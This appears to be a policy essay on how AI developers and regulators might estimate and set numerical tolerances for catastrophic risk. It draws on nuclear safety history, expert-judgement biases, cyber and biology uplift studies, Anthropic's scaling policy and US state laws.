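Every count is several times higher than the prediction, but the counts don't clearly show that the prediction was wrong. If Fukushima counts as one accident, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, the 95% confidence interval runs from one accident in about 1,650 reactor-years to one in 23,000, which just includes the prediction. If all five damaged cores count as independent events, the lowest rate in the interval is one in 8,900, well above the prediction.

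The comparison is also unfair in some ways. The *Reactor Safety Study* examined two American plants, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design without the strong containment building of an American reactor. Operators also made changes after each accident, so the historical average may overstate today's risk. But a comparison that leaves out every accident the analysts did not have in mind no longer tests whether they thought of enough possible accidents.

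The dispute had started before Chernobyl. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the WASH-1400 study's predictions with the operating record of commercial reactors. It also cited an EPRI report, which concluded that the study's error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated".

AI developers have far less experience to draw on. To show with 95% confidence that a model's risk of catastrophe is below 1% per year, a developer would need about 300 model-years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to be similar enough to count together. If ten models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of over 20%.

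### How people judge parts and wholes

Where there is no record of accidents, developers have to ask experts for estimates. Two sets of experiments suggest that those estimates will depend on how developers divide the risks.

In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked what share of failures each would cause. The full diagram had six named groups of causes, including the battery and the ignition, and a seventh called "all other problems". People who saw it put 7.8% of failures in the seventh group.

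Other people saw a diagram without the starter, the ignition or vandalism. The share of failures they assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, judging by the answers to the full diagram, because that group now included the missing causes. It rose only to 14%. Car mechanics made the same mistake, putting about 22% of failures in that group when they should have put about 44% there. People tended to assume that the diagram showed nearly all the causes, and knowing about cars reduced this error but didn't eliminate it.

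A panel that sees a list of four AI risk domains may likewise assign too little of the risk to "other". Suppose the four domains add up to 0.8%. If the panel puts 14% of all risk in "other", as the car owners did, the total is 0.93% and the release meets a 1% tolerance. If "other" really makes up 46.8% of the risk, the total is 1.5%.

Dividing a risk into parts can also make it seem larger. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. When they judged seven narrower natural causes, the total was 127%, which is impossible. Naming a cause seems to bring to mind ways of dying that people overlook when thinking about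 the whole category.

If experts rate four AI domains separately, the sum may therefore be higher than the figure they would give for the total. A developer that split cyber into attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks might get a higher estimate without learning anything new about its model. But the single judgement isn't necessarily more accurate. Natural causes account for over 90% of American deaths, so the summed estimate of 73% was closer to the truth than the single estimate of 58%.

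The developer could ask one group of experts to rate the risk in each domain and another to rate the total risk, then ask both to explain any difference. It could also show every domain panel the same full list of risks, including a detailed "other" category, so that each panel sees the alternatives when judging its own domain.

### Current estimates for cyber and biology

The most developed numerical estimates for AI are in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, including the ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms from the first section. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success to get the expected yearly damage in money. Murray and colleagues estimated this damage without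 AI, with the best AI available in 2025, and with AI that could solve every task in two sets of cybersecurity tests.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to make estimates for the ransomware model. These nine gave best guesses and plausible ranges, discussed their differences in a workshop, and then answered again. Each expert made about 50 estimates for this one model. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five imaginary experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

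On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, sometimes 70% lower. Such errors compound because the model multiplies its inputs. If two inputs are each 70% too low, the estimated damage is 9% of the correct figure.

The human experts were also an imperfect standard. They disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew with the AI's assumed abilities. One expert's figure for an attack with AI help was a third of the starting value without AI. Experts far from the group's average did not reliably express less confidence by giving wider ranges.

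The estimated risk was higher with AI in seven of the nine models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures so that experts could identify the specific numbers they disputed. A developer that added these cyber estimates to a human panel's biology estimates would also have to check whether the two sources were equally cautious.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no filters to block dangerous exchanges.

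Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did better at some individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. A biology team that entered zero in the total because the main result was not significant would ignore most of this range.

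### From an interval to a total

Suppose the imagined developer uses this result to estimate the added risk from novices. If the yearly chance of catastrophe from novices is b without the model, and the model multiplies it by u, the added risk is b × (u − 1). If b is 0.2%, the added risk is about 0.08% when u is 1.42 and about 0.32% when u is 2.62.

The developer does not know b either. The table shows the total risk across all domains, assuming the other risks add up to 0.75% and b could be ten times lower or higher. All the figures except the three multipliers are invented.

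| Risk from novices without the model | Total if u is 0.74 | Total if u is 1.42 | Total if u is 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.74% | 0.76% | 0.78% |
| 0.2% | 0.70% | 0.83% | 1.07% |
| 2% | 0.23% | 1.59% | 3.99% |

In the middle row, the release meets the 1% tolerance on the best estimate but fails at the top of the trial's interval. If the risk without the model is 0.02%, the trial's result hardly matters, and if it is 2%, the release fails even on the best estimate. The total therefore depends at least as much on the risk without the model, which no laboratory trial can measure, as on the trial's result. The corners of the table are less likely than the middle because both inputs would have to be extreme at once, but the developer would need a simulation to work out how much less likely.

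The trial's interval covers only part of the uncertainty about u. The trial tested beginners working alone with mid-2025 models, but developers have since released much more capable models, and an attacker might have some training or work in a group. The trial also did not measure whether a model encourages more people to try.

A developer could also misuse the 1.42 by multiplying it across three successive tasks, which would give an increase of 2.9 times. But the statistical model's estimate for completing all three central tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

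### Risks that nobody has listed

Better estimates for the listed domains do not account for harms outside them. Lewis and colleagues thought it was impossible in principle to list every way a reactor could fail. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that the analysts had left out only small contributions to the total risk.

The rule on missing hazards that applied at Paks has the same aim. It also lets an operator use a limited-scope PSA if the safety criterion covers only certain risks.

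An AI developer would struggle to show that the missing risks are small or to justify the size of its reserve. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

Narrowing the criterion would be easier. The developer could state that its 1% limit covers only biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It would then know what it was comparing with the limit, but it could not tell the public that its model's chance of causing a catastrophe was below 1%.

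### What a rough total can still show

Risk estimates may show which risk is largest even when their total is too uncertain to compare with a limit. Suppose the developer estimates a biology risk of 0.5% and a cyber risk of 0.05%, and either figure could be three times too high or too low. The biology risk is then between 0.17% and 1.5%, and the cyber risk is between 0.017% and 0.15%. Biology is the larger risk throughout these ranges, so the developer knows to look at it first. But the sum could be anywhere from 0.18% to 1.65%, so the developer can't tell whether the release meets a 1% tolerance. If the estimates could be off by a factor of ten, the developer couldn't be sure of the ranking either.

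The *Reactor Safety Study* supports this use of a total, within limits. It was right to stress small leaks and ordinary disturbances, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its research and regulatory priorities to match. But it was probably wrong to call fires and earthquakes negligible, and it analysed these much less thoroughly than faults inside the plant. AI developers should therefore trust a ranking of attack scenarios that one team has modelled in the same way more than a ranking of biological risks against loss-of-control risks, which are assessed by methods that have little in common.

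A rough total can also be enough for a decision if it is far from the limit. If the limit is 1%, an estimate of 0.01% could be 50 times too low and the release would still pass. With an estimate of 0.8%, the release would fail if the true risk were more than 25% higher than estimated. In a close case, the chief executive can at least find out which assumption the release depends on. In the novice example, it is the 0.2% risk without the model. If nobody can defend that figure, she has a reason to restrict access to the model even though the total is under the limit.

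## What the total tolerance should cover and who should set it

Even if the chief executive had a good estimate of total risk, she would need to know what a 1% limit covers before comparing the two. The limit could be the most risk she accepts from one model, from everything her company runs, or from the whole industry. It could apply to one release, one year or the next twenty years.

### The same 1% at different scopes

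Suppose a developer takes a 1% risk of catastrophe 20 times, and the risks are independent. The chance of getting through all 20 without a catastrophe is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so the chance of at least one is 18.2%. The arithmetic is the same for 20 releases, 20 years of operation, or 20 companies that each run one model for a year. To keep the combined risk at 1%, each risk would have to be about 0.05%.

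The table shows how much risk an industry of five developers could create without anyone exceeding a 1% limit. It assumes that each developer releases a model every two months, which is about the pace of recent releases according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and that each risk is independent and exactly at its limit.

| A limit of 1% on | Industry risk in one year | Industry risk over 20 years |
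|---|---|---|
| Each release | 26% | 99.8% |
| Each developer in each year | 4.9% | 63% |
| The whole industry in each year | 1% | 18.2% |
| The whole industry over 20 years | 0.05%, if spread evenly | 1% |

If the limit applies to each release, a company could double its permitted risk by releasing twice as many models. A yearly limit on the whole company prevents this, but the company then has to count the risk from old models it still sells as well as from the new one.

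Independence is a strong assumption for successive years at one company. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's safeguards make a catastrophe practically impossible, and a 10% chance that they leave a risk of 10% every year. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the risk over 20 years is 10% × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 8.8%, less than half the 18.2% that independence implies. After ten years without a catastrophe, the company could also lower its estimate for the next year to about 0.4%. This requires its models and safeguards to have stayed much the same, and AI developers replace their models too often to rely on that.

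### One model or the whole company

The overall judgement in Anthropic's Risk Reports covers the company rather than a single release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each report describes the risks as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The report covers every public model, and any internal model that Anthropic has found to pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

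The policy defines absolute risk as the risk left after the company's safeguards, but doesn't specify a time period. A "low" rating could cover the next few months, a year or the whole life of the models, so it couldn't be compared with a yearly tolerance even if "low" had a numerical meaning.

The choice between assessing one model and the whole company can also change whether a developer has crossed a threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In version 3.4, Anthropic can also reach the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double that pace and automated research is a plausible cause.

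On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on future models and its "overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. But in an assessment dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, so a safety case for that model alone would have recorded a pass. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

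### Marginal and absolute risk

A company's total still leaves out the risk from its competitors. Anthropic's February report therefore considered both marginal risk, which is what one developer adds to the risk from all the others, and absolute risk, which the report used to mean the risk if all developers had similar models and practices.

Suppose 20 developers each create an independent 1% risk of catastrophe per year, for a combined annual risk of 18.2%. If one developer withdrew its models, the total would fall to 17.4%, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 0.8 percentage points to a much larger risk. If all 20 keep their models deployed for that reason, the public bears the full 18.2%.

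Marginal risk can be even more misleading when the developers' risks overlap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a group of attackers will cause a catastrophe this year, and that any one of the 20 models would give them the help they need. If one company withdraws, the attackers use another company's model and the risk is still 1%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, and so is the sum of all 20, even though the risk would disappear if all 20 companies withdrew.

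A limit on each developer's marginal risk therefore can't guarantee a limit on the industry's total risk. Marginal risk is still useful for estimating how much safer people would be if one company withdrew its models and nobody else changed what they did. The actual effect would also depend on how others responded. Competitors might release their models sooner to win the customers who had lost access, or the withdrawal might persuade a government to restrict every developer.

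### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It said that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

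The company also had practical reasons. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic said that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use these tests to argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Some of the protection Anthropic might need for more capable models was also beyond any single company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

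Anthropic's older policies already took competitors' behaviour into account. GovAI found that the original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

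GovAI's reviewers still objected to the loss of the commitment to pause, because the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning that could push others to act, but they did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high and then justified deployment anyway. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believed that no company could solve the problem alone.

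On balance, they preferred the new policy to the realistic alternatives. Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had followed the commitment. If it had kept the commitment but used the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it more honest to drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks.

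The new policy does make it harder to hide an argument based only on marginal risk. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

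But none of this requires Anthropic to stop. thezvi objects that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough. He also objects that the promises about competitors don't cover the situation he thinks most likely, in which a strong competitor has weaker safety measures. One promise applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead. In the other, Anthropic says it will delay if all its main competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

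### Where a number could come from

Older industries have published numerical tolerances, but most of them protect a different group of people from those an AI catastrophe might kill.

In a 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the NRC said that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, this goal allows a yearly risk of one in two million. A parallel goal uses 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer.

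The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, started from the most risk that society would tolerate. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that the yearly risk of death should be at most 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom an activity imposes a risk. It considered a yearly risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". ONR's two levels for individual risk from accidents match HSE's figures for the public. Between those levels, HSE, like ONR, expects every reasonably practicable reduction in risk.

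These are all limits on the risk to one person, so they allow more deaths when more people are exposed. If 10,000 people live near a reactor and each has a one in two million chance of being killed by it each year, the expected toll is one death in 200 years. If an AI model posed the same risk to each of the world's roughly eight billion people, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year. The model could cause four catastrophes a year that each killed 1,000 people and still meet the limit, as long as the deaths fell evenly across the world's population.

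AI therefore needs a limit on events that kill many people at once. HSE also regarded an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single major industrial site. This limit applies to each site separately, so with 100 independent sites at the limit, such an accident would happen about once in 50 years.

Published limits for AI cover society as a whole but differ widely. The 0.1% limit from Clymer and colleagues applies to a catastrophe during one deployment window. The limit of one in ten million from Buhl and colleagues applies to an event with at least 1,000 deaths in one year. If the deployment window were also a year, the first limit would allow 10,000 times as much risk as the second. Both limits were illustrative, and neither came from a study of what the public would accept.

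| Limit | Whose risk it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NRC: 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | An average person living near the plant | One nuclear plant |
| HSE: 1 in 10,000 per year | One member of the public | An industrial activity |
| HSE: 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years | Everyone an accident could kill | One major industrial site |
| Clymer and colleagues: 0.1% per deployment window | Society | One deployment |
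| Buhl and colleagues: 1,000 or more deaths once in ten million years | Society | One AI system |

An AI regulator could borrow the NRC's method without its figure for individuals. Suppose the yearly chance of a natural pandemic that kills millions were 2%. A limit of 0.1% of that would allow a 0.002% yearly chance, or one in 50,000, of AI causing such a pandemic. The regulator would have to exclude AI from the background risk, because otherwise each dangerous release would raise the limit for the next one.

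### Whether benefits can raise the tolerance

The tolerance set by the NRC's method does not depend on how useful an activity is, so a model that cured diseases would get the same tolerance as one that wrote advertisements. Anthropic's cost-benefit test, by contrast, weighs benefits against risks. thezvi accepts that every decision ultimately rests on that comparison, but worries that a company will use it to justify going ahead whatever the risks.

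Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harms. Companies must then show that they stay within that limit. Because the limit already accounts for the benefits, a company can't cite them again to justify a product that exceeds it. Anthropic, by contrast, weighs the benefits itself, after it has assessed the risks.

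HSE combined the two approaches by setting an upper limit on risk. It treats a risk above that limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Below the limit, a company may consider whether the cost of reducing a risk further is out of proportion to the improvement in safety. An AI developer could do the same by setting a maximum total risk that it would not raise for any benefit, and weighing benefits only below that maximum.

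A separate dispute is whether the benefits must go to the people who bear the risk. Suppose that each year a release would save 300 lives through better medicines and cause an expected 200 deaths from catastrophes. It would save lives on balance, but the 300 might all be patients in rich countries, while the risk of a pandemic falls on everyone. Someone in a poor country who will never get the medicines would be made worse off without her consent.

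A strict rule that everyone must gain would forbid almost any large project, since even a new hospital brings traffic to streets whose residents may never need it. Supporters of the rule could still require the developer to share the benefits, for example by paying for vaccines and disease surveillance in countries that bear the risk, or set a lower risk limit for people who gain nothing. HSE already does something similar by allowing ten times as much risk for workers, who are paid and have some choice about their jobs, as for the public.

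A developer should also count risks and benefits in the same way. If it argues that its model adds no risk because attackers would use a competitor's model instead, it must also accept that patients could often get the same medical help from that competitor. The model's marginal benefit may be as small as its marginal risk. Comparing the full benefits of AI with only the marginal risk of one model would make almost any release look worthwhile.

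Anthropic's argument for having a careful company at the frontier is an answer to this. Such a company provides a marginal benefit if it is more careful than the competitors it displaces. But that benefit is very hard to measure, and every developer may believe that it is the more careful one.

### What the law requires

Only someone with authority over all developers can enforce a limit on their combined risk. A regulator with a 1% tolerance for the industry could give each of five developers 0.2%. If a sixth company entered the market, the regulator would have to cut each share to about 0.17% or accept a total of 1.2%.

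American state laws leave the choice of tolerance to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk and, as GovAI notes, to report on that risk quarterly. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. The definition sets a severity threshold but no maximum acceptable probability, whereas HSE's limit for industrial sites, which also starts at 50 deaths, sets both.

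SB 53 defines a catastrophe by single incident, so ten incidents with 20 deaths each would not count as one. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. An incident with 60 deaths could therefore be a catastrophe under the law but fall outside the overall judgement in a Risk Report.

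New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Neither state sets a numerical limit on the total risk from a model, a company or the industry. Developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept and must describe their process publicly.

Federal law could replace these rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. He thought the bill was not clearly better than no federal law. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who objected that the bill seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a dangerous system.

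In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving regulators stronger powers. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. Regulators could block its training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risks unacceptable. They would still need to decide what level of risk was unacceptable, and whether to apply that limit to each model or to the industry's total risk.

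A national regulator also has no power over developers in other countries. If the United States limited its own companies to a total risk of 1% while foreign companies created another 3%, Americans could face a risk of about 4%. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, and that countries agree on common standards of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering those standards. Countries that agreed on the standards could still differ on how much risk to accept.
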